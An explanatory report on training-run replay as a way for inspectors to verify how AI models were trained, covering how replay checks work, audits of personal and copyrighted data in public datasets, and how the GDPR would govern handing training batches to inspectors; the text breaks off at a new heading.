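# Privacy, copyright and licensing limits on handing AI training data to inspectors

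## Why replaying a training run needs the original data

Replay is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. An inspector takes a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeats a stretch of training with the same data and settings, and checks whether the result matches the next copy the developer saved. The inspector might be a regulator, an auditor or, under some future treaty, a foreign state. Researchers proposed the method because rules on AI training are hard to police from outside. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

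Replaying a training run requires the same data, which creates a legal problem. A large model's training data may include personal information, copyrighted books, licensed datasets and customers' conversations, and the developer may have no right to share any of it.

### How a replay works

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a group of examples, called a batch, measures how badly the model predicts them, and calculates the gradient, the direction to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the result depends on the order of the batches as well as their content. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The stretch of training between two checkpoints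 is called a segment.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ran their main experiments in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, a small language model even then. They trained it for 18,000 steps on batches of 491,520 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Anyone replaying the segment between two consecutive checkpoints therefore needs all of its roughly 490 million tokens.

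Before a replay, the developer declares a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the settings (the model's design, the random seeds, sometimes details of the hardware and software) and the checkpoints. The inspector picks a segment at random or because it looks odd, such as one with an unusually large jump in the weights. The inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, along with any running totals that the training method carries from step to step, and repeats the training on the declared batches. If the developer's account is true, the resulting weights should be very near the next declared checkpoint. Many papers call the developer the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

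A government that routinely repeated whole training runs would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers together, Choi and colleagues note, and nobody proposes this. Checking a random sample of segments costs far less. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate for their own replay test, in *SciCheck*, that if a developer made up a share $s$ of its segments, $k$ random draws will hit at least one of them with probability of at least $1-(1-s)^k$. By that formula, an inspector needs 29 draws for a 95% chance of catching a run in which one-tenth of the segments are made up, and a higher chance requires opening more of the data.

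### Measuring the match

"Very near" needs a definition, because even an honest replay does not reproduce the weights exactly. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the terms, and different chips add in different orders. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, treat telling this harmless drift apart from cheating as the central difficulty of replay. Choi and colleagues deal with it by comparing the gap between the two end points with the distance that the weights travelled:

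$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)}, \qquad \hat W_i = R(W_{i-1}, \Pi_i, c; M)$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat W_i$ is where the replay ends. $R$ stands for the training procedure, $\Pi_i$ for the segment's data in order, $M$ for the settings and $c$ for the random noise of the hardware. The double bars mean the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. A segment counts as reproducible if

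$$\Pr_c(e_i < \epsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Whatever the hardware noise, the error stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$ except with a small probability $\delta$.

If the declared checkpoint and the replay are both 10 units from the starting point and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 0.02. A perfect match gives an error of 0. If the developer skipped the segment and declared the same weights at both ends, the error is 2, the maximum.

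The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch cheats. Inspectors can set it by repeating honest segments and measuring how much the results vary, but this sometimes gives a loose tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar error measure, which divides only by how far the weights moved during the replay. For one type of image classifier, their calibrated tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between runs. At a setting of 0.65, a forged segment passed although only 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights, because operations between the gradient and the update, such as clipping and scaling, can shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. Their test still requires the dataset and the batch schedule.

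### Why a substitute will not do

The formula requires the data itself, because $\Pi_i$ is an input to $R$ and every gradient is computed from particular examples. The training program cannot run on a summary of the dataset, such as a statement that it is two-thirds web pages and one-tenth computer code.

Statistics recorded during training look more promising, since they reveal little about any single example. Nguyen and colleagues built detectors that used only step-by-step statistics on the gradients and weights, and tested them on forged runs that reused statistics from genuine training with a little noise added. Given one forged run and one honest run, the detectors rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rerunning segments on the training data did catch forgeries whenever a sampled segment was wholly invented.

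Replaying a run with other data of the same general kind also fails. Choi and colleagues secretly added material to one segment of their GPT-2 run. In one version they added 50% more web text from the same source as the rest, and in another they added 5% of computer code. In both versions, a replay on the declared data alone ended measurably further from the checkpoint than honest repeats did. Nguyen and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training examples in 405 runs of small models, and all of them failed.

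Those experiments simulated dishonest developers, and neither team replayed a redacted copy. But the formula of Choi and colleagues treats the two end points alike, so the error is the same whichever side had the altered data. An honest developer who trained on the full text and then offers a version with the names blacked out will produce the same sort of gap as a dishonest one who trained on undeclared data, and an inspector looking only at the weights cannot tell which is which.

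It would perhaps take a good deal of redaction to make a replay fail. Choi and colleagues accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points, and say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. Masking a dozen names among 490 million tokens may well leave the error within tolerance. But a tolerance loose enough to allow redactions also allows secret additions with an equally small effect, so an inspector has reason to refuse it. Because small differences can go undetected, a replay may also oblige a developer to show an inspector thousands of copyrighted works and still fail to reveal one that the developer left out.

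Some tests need less data. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and Choi and colleagues use this to check whether a checkpoint resulted from its declared training segment. With a 1% sample of the examples, their new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. An inspector then handles less data, but the sample still consists of real examples, and the test can't detect data that the developer never declared. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the training was correct without any replay. Choi and colleagues judged such methods impractically slow in 2023, and Su and colleagues still call them resource-intensive and hard to deploy at scale.

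### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a good hash function, finding a second piece of data with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing.

A commitment is a value that ties the developer to particular data without revealing them. The developer gives the inspector this value early and later "opens" it by producing the data, and the inspector checks that the data match the value. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a commitment as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of them. A hash alone doesn't achieve this if someone can guess the data, so careful schemes mix in a secret random value, called a salt.

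Replay designs use these tools to stop a developer from rewriting history. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and batches before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights will result. Choi and colleagues go further and calculate the run's random seed from the dataset itself:

$$h_j = H(x_j), \qquad \text{seed} = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n, r)$$

The developer hashes each example $x_j$ with the hash function $H$ to get $h_j$. It then joins these hashes end to end, adds a short random number $r$ of its own choosing, and hashes the whole string to produce the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same model. The scheme does not suit reinforcement learning, where the model helps to generate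 its own data during training, because the developer cannot hash examples that do not exist yet.

An inspector can recompute the seed from the hashes of the examples without reading them, which helps protect privacy. But each example in a replayed segment must match its hash exactly, so a small redaction would fail this check even if it might have passed the comparison of weights. Hashes also cannot replace the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the inspector receives only hashes, but the developer must store all the data they were computed from.

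### What the early designs assumed about access

The idea of rerunning segments comes from "proof-of-learning", a 2021 scheme for showing who owns a model. An owner making a claim has good reason to reveal the training records. Shavit adapted the idea to regulation in 2023, but expected that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, so the inspector would have to work without direct access. In Shavit's proposal, the developer first reports only hashes. It later supplies the actual transcript inside an isolated group of chips that both sides trust, and the inspector learns whether the checks succeeded.

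Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, left confidentiality to future work so they could focus on the tests themselves. They assumed that the inspector was allowed to see the training data and the weights, and that the developer trusted the inspector to keep them safe.

Much of the work needed to keep data confidential during replay remains to be done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists technology to preserve confidentiality among the things that replay still needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of training transcripts as feasible within a year, but calls its contents "highly private" and says the technology for rerunning workloads is not yet mature. Su and colleagues state that their protocol offers no data privacy during a dispute.

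These papers are mainly concerned with secrets that belong to the developer or to a state, such as weights, code and commercial know-how. A developer can waive its own secrecy, but doing so does not waive the rights of the people, authors and customers whose material is in the training batches.

### No duty to replay, and four legal questions

As of early December 2026, no law or treaty appears to require replay. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, a US executive order revoked in January 2025 and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements. All relied on developers' own figures for the computing power used, without an independent technical check. Ansari rates proof-of-training methods, which include replay, as still needing research and development. More recent writing gives no sign of a change. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China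 Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss verification between the two countries as a possibility to explore, and David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Interest may also be moving away from checking training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees more researchers favouring checks that chips run only permitted models, which is arguably easier.

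Legislators and contracting parties wrote the relevant privacy, copyright, contract and export rules for other purposes, so how those rules would apply to a replay is largely a matter of inference. The procedure raises four questions.

Replaying a training run raises the question of whether the developer may disclose the data, because a replay puts whole batches within an outsider's reach, whether or not anyone reads them. It also raises the question of whether anyone may copy the data, because a computer must load a file to train on it, and an inspector who uses separate machines needs a separate copy. Rules on sending data abroad matter when the inspector is a foreign state or the trusted chips are in another country. Limits on keeping data matter because an inspection can come long after training has ended, and the developer must keep the exact batches until then, even if someone whose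 words are in them has asked for their deletion.

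## What has been found in training datasets

Leading developers keep their training data private, but studies of large public datasets give some indication of how often an inspector would encounter protected material. Researchers have searched several of these datasets for personal details, checked the licences attached to others and, in one case, found illegal images.

### Personal data in images

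DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, taken from the web and released in 2023 for training image models. Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They used software to flag possible personal details in the captions and in text visible in the images, then checked flagged samples by eye because the software often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers.

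The sample contained pictures of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, some of them children's. A keyword search for résumés produced 3,770 candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. In 168 cases the team found the person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three matching details. This implies that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people, at 95% confidence. The true number is probably higher, because a keyword search misses some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

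CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by automatically blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random samples and confirmed that the blurring tool had missed a human face in 854 of them. Scaled to the full dataset, that is between 100 and 119 million images at 95% confidence, though most of the missed faces are very small.

CommonPool consists of web links, and each user downloads the images separately. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website blocked access. An inspector replaying the training could not rebuild the original batches from the public list and would need the developer's stored copies.

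### Personal data in text

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023), Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues searched two text datasets for personal details. C4 has 365 million web documents, and The Pile has 211 million documents of many kinds. They checked 200 detections of each type by hand and scored how well each overlapped with a real personal detail. The better of their two tools scored 99% on email addresses, 52% on names and 13% on credit card numbers. Their email figures imply about 9 million addresses in C4, or one for every 40 documents.

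Most documents with personal details had only a few, but some were bulk leaks. Of the 100 C4 documents with the most personal details detected, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names, and another 8 were US voter lists with home addresses.

Estimates for other types of data can differ enormously. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that The Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, after a check of 100 matches suggested that 65% were real. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used stricter rules and counted about 278,000 numbers in the usual North American format. They also checked 250 matches from the older detector and found that almost none were real. They sampled evenly across five kinds of text, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two email estimates, 19.8 million and 12.6 million, are much closer.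 The newer one is also based on 250 checked matches, so its margin of error is roughly 7% either way if those matches were representative.

Names are far more common than contact details. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) used software to search 2.61 million Japanese web texts and detected names in 1.06 million of them (41%). They then looked for information that Japanese law treats as sensitive, such as a named person's medical history, disability or criminal record. Two small language models screened the texts and a larger one made the final decision, flagging 1,216 texts (0.05%). Two people checked 954 of these and judged that 90% were correctly flagged.

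The 0.05% figure is a minimum, because a text had to pass every stage to count. One of the small models alone flagged 72,262 texts, and of 100 that were checked by hand, 11 were correctly flagged. This implies about 8,000 sensitive texts, or 0.3% of the sample, though the margin of error is wide because only 100 were checked.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), a small team read all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset drawn from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, rather than relying on detectors. They found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages (4.0%), including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Because the team checked every page, the rate has no sampling error, though about half the pages had only one reader. The rate excludes names, which appear on a large share of the pages, and it may not carry over to web text because the pages are old office papers.

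Larson and Leach then tested four automatic detectors against the human readings. The best found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number and the worst 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive data that the readers had recorded, which suggests that a developer could not rely on such software to clear a batch before showing it to an inspector. Human reading can also compromise privacy. Larson and Leach decided against hiring crowdworkers partly because it would have exposed the pages to many more people, and Subramani and colleagues gave the same reason in 2023 and 2026 when they warned against outsourcing the work.

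*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open dataset of three trillion tokens, reports that its filters found email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses in about 0.02% of its web documents. That is less than a hundredth of C4's rate for email addresses alone, although both datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Different search patterns and earlier filtering may explain some of the difference.

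### Conversations with chatbots

Some training data come from people's conversations with AI systems. The French government runs a website where visitors compare chatbots, and it publishes the conversations for others to use. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a language model screens the conversations first, and the site drops the roughly 5% that seem to contain personal data. Visitors need no account and give no name. A company's ordinary chat logs, which often belong to named accounts, could well contain more personal data.

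Whether such logs enter a training run depends on the developer's terms, which can differ between consumer and business accounts and change over time. To know what a batch could lawfully include, an inspector would need the terms that applied when the developer collected each conversation.

### Copyrighted works and unreliable licences

Copyrighted works are harder to count than email addresses because a text rarely shows who owns it and, in most countries, copyright arises without registration. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) say in *Common Corpus* that training datasets often include large portions of copyrighted or proprietary content, but this is a general description, not a measured rate. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the blog hosts Blogspot and WordPress among the most frequent sites in Common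 Crawl. The copyright in most of those posts presumably belongs to the people who wrote them.

The Pile is no longer online, and its replacement, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. The replacement helps developers of new models, but replaying the training of a model that used The Pile would still require the old text.

Licence labels, which could show what a developer may share, are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. More than 70% had no specified licence on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code, models and data. Searching papers and original sources by hand reduced that share to 30%. Of the Hugging Face labels analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category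 of permitted use from the one its creator had chosen, and the label was often more permissive.

Later audits covered more material in less depth. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 96.5% of 3,338 datasets had no licence file, though some may state their terms elsewhere. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models into the software built on them and found that restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of cases.

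None of these audits used a random sample of all training data, so a statistical margin of error would mean little. Mahari and colleagues chose widely used collections. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another audit of popular models and datasets, could include only models whose developers declare their training data, and those developers may be more or less careful than others. But labelling errors are common enough that a developer who relied on labels could easily promise an inspector access it had no right to give.

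### Illegal images

LAION-5B was a collection of about five billion image links with captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and other well-known image generators on parts of it. Hong and colleagues recount that its makers took it down in December 2023 after a researcher, David Thiel, found child sexual abuse material in it. The makers released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the detected images.

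For an inspection, the frequency of such images matters less than the frequency of email addresses. Possessing even one such image is a crime in many countries, so a single image is enough to make it unlawful there to keep or pass on an exact copy of a batch. If the image is removed, the batch no longer matches its original hashes.

### How much a replay would expose

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean for an inspection. Cankaya and colleagues note that 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of its traffic records. The same arithmetic would apply to randomly chosen training steps, if the inspector could recognise every false step it checked:

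$$1-(1-0.001)^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, gives realistic sizes. Its smaller model trained on 4 million tokens per step, and the web pages collected for it averaged about 840 tokens. With 4 million tokens per step and a round 1,000 tokens per document, the inspector's sample contains

$$3{,}200 \times \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 12.8 \text{ million documents}$$

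The table applies the measured rates to that sample.

| What was counted | Measured rate | In 12.8 million documents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with a detected name (Japanese web) | 41% | 5.2 million | Minamoto and colleagues |
| Pages with sensitive data, names excluded (scanned office papers) | 4.0% | 510,000 | Larson and Leach |
| Email addresses (The Pile) | 33 per million tokens | 420,000 addresses | Subramani and colleagues, 2026 count |
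| Texts with sensitive data about a named person (Japanese web) | 0.05% to 0.3% | 6,000 to 39,000 | Minamoto and colleagues |
| Documents matching contact-detail filters (Common Crawl) | 0.02% | 2,600 | *Dolma* |

The rows overlap, so their totals can't be added. Each is valid only if the developer's data resemble the dataset in question and the detectors work equally well on both. Some documents contain several email addresses, so fewer than 420,000 documents would contain at least one. Some of the names belong to dead or fictional people. The Olmo team used some of its best web pages up to seven times, so the sample would contain fewer than 12.8 million different documents.

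The estimate therefore varies by a factor of about 2,000, depending mostly on whether a name alone counts as personal details. Even at the lowest rate, thousands of documents would contain personal details, so an inspector who samples web text on this scale should expect to receive some. The figure for images needs no extrapolation because Hong and colleagues' sample was the same size. It contained at least 168 résumés of people they could trace.

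The calculation also assumes that the developer saved a checkpoint before and after every sampled step. If it saved one only every 1,000 steps, as Choi and colleagues did, each segment would contain 4 million documents at these batch sizes. An inspector would need 29 segments, containing 116 million documents, for a 95% chance of catching a run in which one-tenth of the segments were faked.

### Why closed datasets may differ

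All of these counts come from datasets that outsiders could obtain. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. The data behind the most capable commercial models are mostly secret, and the developers of those models may filter their data more heavily, buy licensed material and generate some of their text with other models.

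Filtering reduces some kinds of personal data more than others. The Olmo team removed 4.9% of its 156 million PDF documents because they appeared to contain personal information unsuited to publication. FineWeb-2, a web dataset of 5 billion documents, masks email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained on part of FineWeb-2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain.

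Synthetic text may contain less personal data, though it is often based on text people wrote. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage were synthetic, including 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer text made from Reddit content. Where a useful dataset lacked a permissive licence, the Olmo 3 team sometimes generated new data modelled on it.

A closed dataset could contain fewer email addresses than The Pile and still be harder to show to an inspector, because it may include licensed archives and customer conversations, which often come with promises about who may see them.

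## Data protection law and disclosure to an inspector

In Europe, a replay would have to comply with the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes storing it, sending it or making it available. Letting an inspector use a batch is therefore processing, even if only machines handle the text. The law applies to developers established in the EU, and to developers elsewhere when the processing relates to offering services to people in the EU. A US developer with users in the EU might argue that a replay for a US regulator is unrelated to the service it offers them.

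We have to infer how the GDPR would apply to a replay, and the answer depends heavily on who the inspector is. The table compares an EU authority with a statutory power to inspect, a private auditor under contract to the developer, and a body from outside the EU, such as a foreign regulator or an inspectorate created by treaty. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf.

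| | EU authority | Private auditor | Foreign or treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's role | Controller | Processor or controller, depending on its independence | Controller |
| Developer's likely legal basis | Legal obligation | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest, unless EU or national law adopts the duty |
| Route for sensitive data | A law with safeguards | None that clearly fits | None that clearly fits without such a law |
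| Must the developer tell people about this recipient? | Not for a particular inquiry | Yes | Yes |

### Whether a batch is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A batch of web text containing names and email addresses clearly qualifies. A batch without those details is harder to classify, because the inspector may be unable to identify people whom the developer could.

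The main authority on this point is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Some commenters complained that the Board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

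The Court of Justice held that coded data are still personal data for whoever has the key, but may be anonymous for a recipient that can neither undo the coding nor identify the people in another way, such as by checking the text against other sources. If the recipient might pass them to someone who could identify the people, they are personal data for that transfer too. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, which the court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

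A developer could try this argument with customer conversations by replacing account names with random codes and keeping the key. But people often mention their jobs, towns and illnesses to a chatbot, and these details can identify them without a name. The argument is even weaker for web text, because an inspector can often find the original page by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators agree on common interpretations, has since applied the judgment to datasets generally in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the draft for public consultation in July, so the details may change. Two points in the draft matter for inspections.

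A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone cannot make data anonymous, so an auditor's promise not to look anyone up would not take a batch of training data outside the GDPR. The EDPB treats contractual terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore them. A legal prohibition can make data anonymous, since regulators may generally assume that people obey the law. That assumption fails if there is good evidence that the people concerned would disregard the law, so even a statutory ban may not be enough when the inspector is a foreign state. The EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those who may need to be considered.

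A dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If only some records are personal data, the GDPR still covers the whole set unless the holder treats the parts separately. They cannot be treated separately when training is replayed, because every example in a batch contributes to the same gradient, so one traceable résumé brings the whole batch under the GDPR.

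### Whether removing names would help

Removing names after training would make a batch less intrusive, but would rarely make it anonymous. The EDPB notes that a combination of ordinary attributes can single someone out: a street may have many dogs and many people in black suits, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. Automatic tools also miss names. The segments in Choi and colleagues' experiment had about 490 million tokens each, which would be roughly 490,000 documents of 1,000 tokens. If 41% of those documents contained a name, as Minamoto and colleagues found in Japanese web text, a tool that missed names in only 1% of the documents that had them would still leave names in about 2,000 documents.

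Removing names at that stage also undermines the hash check and the comparison of weights, so the inspection would be less reliable and the GDPR would still apply.

Removing names before training avoids this problem, because the model then trains on the edited text. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB's earlier opinion on AI models, suggests replacing real names and email addresses in the training set with fake ones. It describes this as particularly suitable where the actual details do not matter, as in training language models. A developer that did this could show an inspector the same edited batches, with their hashes intact. The batches would probably still contain some personal data, but the developer would have a better case for disclosing them. This does not help with models already trained on unedited text, and training on fake names would presumably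 leave a model with less information about real public figures.

For an existing model, an inspector could use two versions of the batch. A machine would replay the exact data, and anyone who needed to read examples would see a copy with the names masked. The replay would still count as processing, but fewer people would see anything private.

### Who is responsible for the data

The developer is normally the controller of its training data. An authority that decides for itself what to investigate becomes a controller of the data it receives, unless the statute assigns that role to someone else. The same presumably applies to a foreign inspectorate.

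A private auditor could be either a controller or a processor. In the EDPB's draft guidelines, an agency that analyses customer records for a retailer is a processor, so the records are personal data for the agency if they are personal data for the retailer. The guidelines also describe a research institute that receives hospital records and decides independently how to study them. Those records are personal data for the institute if the institute itself could identify the patients.

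A developer may prefer its auditor to be a processor, because the auditor then needs no separate purpose of its own. But a processor works on behalf of the company it is supposed to be checking. According to the GDPR's preamble, when the work ends, the controller chooses whether the processor returns or deletes the data, unless the law requires the processor to keep them. A developer that disliked an audit's findings could therefore insist that the auditor keep no copy of the batches those findings were based on. An auditor free to choose its own segments, methods and conclusions is more credible, but looks more like a controller and needs its own legal basis.

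The EDPB cites an earlier Court of Justice judgment that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide why and how they are used. An inspector who orders a replay of particular segments inside the developer's building, and receives only the result, might therefore share responsibility for the replay.

### The legal basis

Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is unrealistic for scraped text because the developer has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned in it. The bases most likely to fit an inspection are a legal obligation, a public task and a legitimate interest.

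If a statute requires a developer to hand over data, the developer can rely on that legal obligation to disclose the data, and the authority can rely on its public task to use it. EU or national law must create the obligation or task, and that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate. The purpose of the processing must either be set out in that law or be necessary for the task.

It is unclear how specific the statute must be. The GDPR's preamble allows one law to cover many kinds of processing, so a general power to inspect might include replay without naming it. But under the preamble, such a law should also be clear and precise, and its application should be foreseeable. A developer could object that it could not foresee from a general duty to cooperate that it might have to hand over millions of documents.

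The GDPR gives privacy regulators powers to obtain personal data and enter premises. These powers exist to enforce data protection, so a privacy regulator probably could not use them just to check how much computing power a developer had used. An AI safety inspector would need authority under another law, such as the EU's AI Act.

A legal obligation for this purpose must come from EU or member state law, so an order from a foreign government does not count. The same is true of a treaty that neither the EU nor the relevant member state has joined. If either joined one and wrote its inspection duties into law, a treaty inspector would have much the same legal basis as a domestic authority, although the separate rules on sending data abroad would still apply.

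A developer that volunteers for an audit has no such statute behind it and will usually have to rely on a legitimate interest. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB sets out a test with three conditions:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, as opposed to speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, and no less intrusive method would achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

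Proving that a declaration about training is true would probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a regulator may ask why the developer could not have offered a smaller sample or kept the data on its own premises. The third depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and someone who wrote a forum post ten years ago is unlikely to expect an AI auditor to receive it. The EDPB also warns that mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people can reasonably expect it.

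The developer can also argue that an audit reporting only whether two sets of weights match has little effect on anyone whose data is in the batch, and that it might expose a developer that had used people's data unlawfully. The EDPB accepts that benefits to the people concerned can count in the balancing test. With strict security and a small sample, a voluntary audit could well be lawful.

But the developer makes that judgement itself, and a regulator or court may later disagree. When a statute requires the disclosure, the legislature has already done much of the weighing. People also have a right to object to processing based on a legitimate interest or a public task, and the developer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. If a few objections succeeded, the developer would have to remove those people's posts from the batch, and the replay would no longer be exact.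 The right to object does not apply to a disclosure based on a legal obligation.

### Whether inspection is a compatible purpose

Under the GDPR, a controller cannot collect personal data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. An exception allows uses based on EU or national law that protects an important public objective, such as public security, and it is likely to cover many statutory inspections. A developer whose disclosure falls outside the exception must compare the old purpose with the new one, considering how closely the two are linked, how the data were collected, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the people concerned and what safeguards exist.

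There is a good case for replay on the first point, since it repeats the original computation to check the result. The consequences for individuals are also small if the data stay in a sealed system and the inspector learns only whether the weights match. The case is much weaker if the inspector takes away a copy and could search it for other purposes. The same audit might therefore be compatible if the inspector works inside a sealed system, but not if the developer sends out a hard drive.

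According to the preamble, if the purposes are compatible, the controller needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. This helps only if the collection was lawful. For scraped text, the inspector may be trying to find out whether it was. It also helps only the developer, because an auditor acting as an independent controller would still need its own legal basis.

### Sensitive data

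Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and several other matters unless an exception applies. The processing also needs a legal basis. The EDPB's 2024 opinion cites a Court of Justice ruling against Meta about data that a company collects in bulk. Under that ruling, if the company cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes the prohibition apply to the whole set.

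Sensitive information about a named person has been found in between 0.05% and 0.3% of documents in Japanese web text. At those rates, a segment of 490,000 documents would contain roughly 250 to 1,500 such documents, and a single training step with 4,000 documents would contain between 2 and 12 on average. These figures are only a rough guide because Japanese law defines sensitive data differently from the GDPR, but an inspector should assume that every segment of web text contains some sensitive information.

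A statutory inspection could use the exception for substantial public interest, which requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards for the people concerned. A private auditor has no obvious equivalent. Explicit consent is as impractical here as ordinary consent. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the EDPB stresses that the person must have intended this and shown it by a clear affirmative act. This exception might cover a patient's description of their own illness on a public blog, but it would not cover a relative's description of it.

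This may be the most serious obstacle to voluntary replay in Europe, because good security and a strong interest do not lift the prohibition. The same difficulty affects training. A developer that has found an exception for training on web text might be able to extend it to an audit, but one that has found no exception would repeat the breach during the audit.

### How much data an inspector may use

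The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows the use of only as much personal data as the purpose requires, so an inspector would first have to explain why a less intrusive check would not be enough. In a footnote to its 2024 opinion, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who argued in an earlier case that a less intrusive alternative only has to be adequate, not the best method available. Developers could use this argument against replay. The inspector's best answer would be evidence that the alternatives are inadequate, such as Nguyen and colleagues' finding that detectors using only training statistics were barely better than guessing.

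If replay is necessary, the inspector must still choose how much of the run to repeat. If one-tenth of the segments are faked, the inspector needs to draw 29 at random for a 95% chance of catching one, however long the segments are. At 4,000 documents per step, 29 segments of 1,000 steps expose 116 million documents, while 29 segments of 100 steps expose 11.6 million. A developer that saved checkpoints ten times as often could therefore cut the disclosure by 90%, but would have to store ten times as many copies of the weights.

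This works if the faked steps are next to each other. If the developer spreads them thinly, with one false step in every tenth long segment, only 1% of the short segments contain a fake. The inspector then needs 299 draws for the same 95% chance and handles about 120 million documents, so using shorter segments does not reduce the amount of data disclosed. Even so, minimisation gives developers a reason to save checkpoints often, and a regulator could reasonably ask why they had not.

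The GDPR's preamble advises more specifically that requests from public authorities should be in writing, give reasons, be occasional and not cover a whole filing system. The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding on its own. A training set may also fall outside the definition of a filing system, which is a structured set of personal data searchable by specific criteria. Still, a request for 29 randomly chosen segments fits the advice far better than a permanent connection to all of a developer's training data.

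### Who must be told

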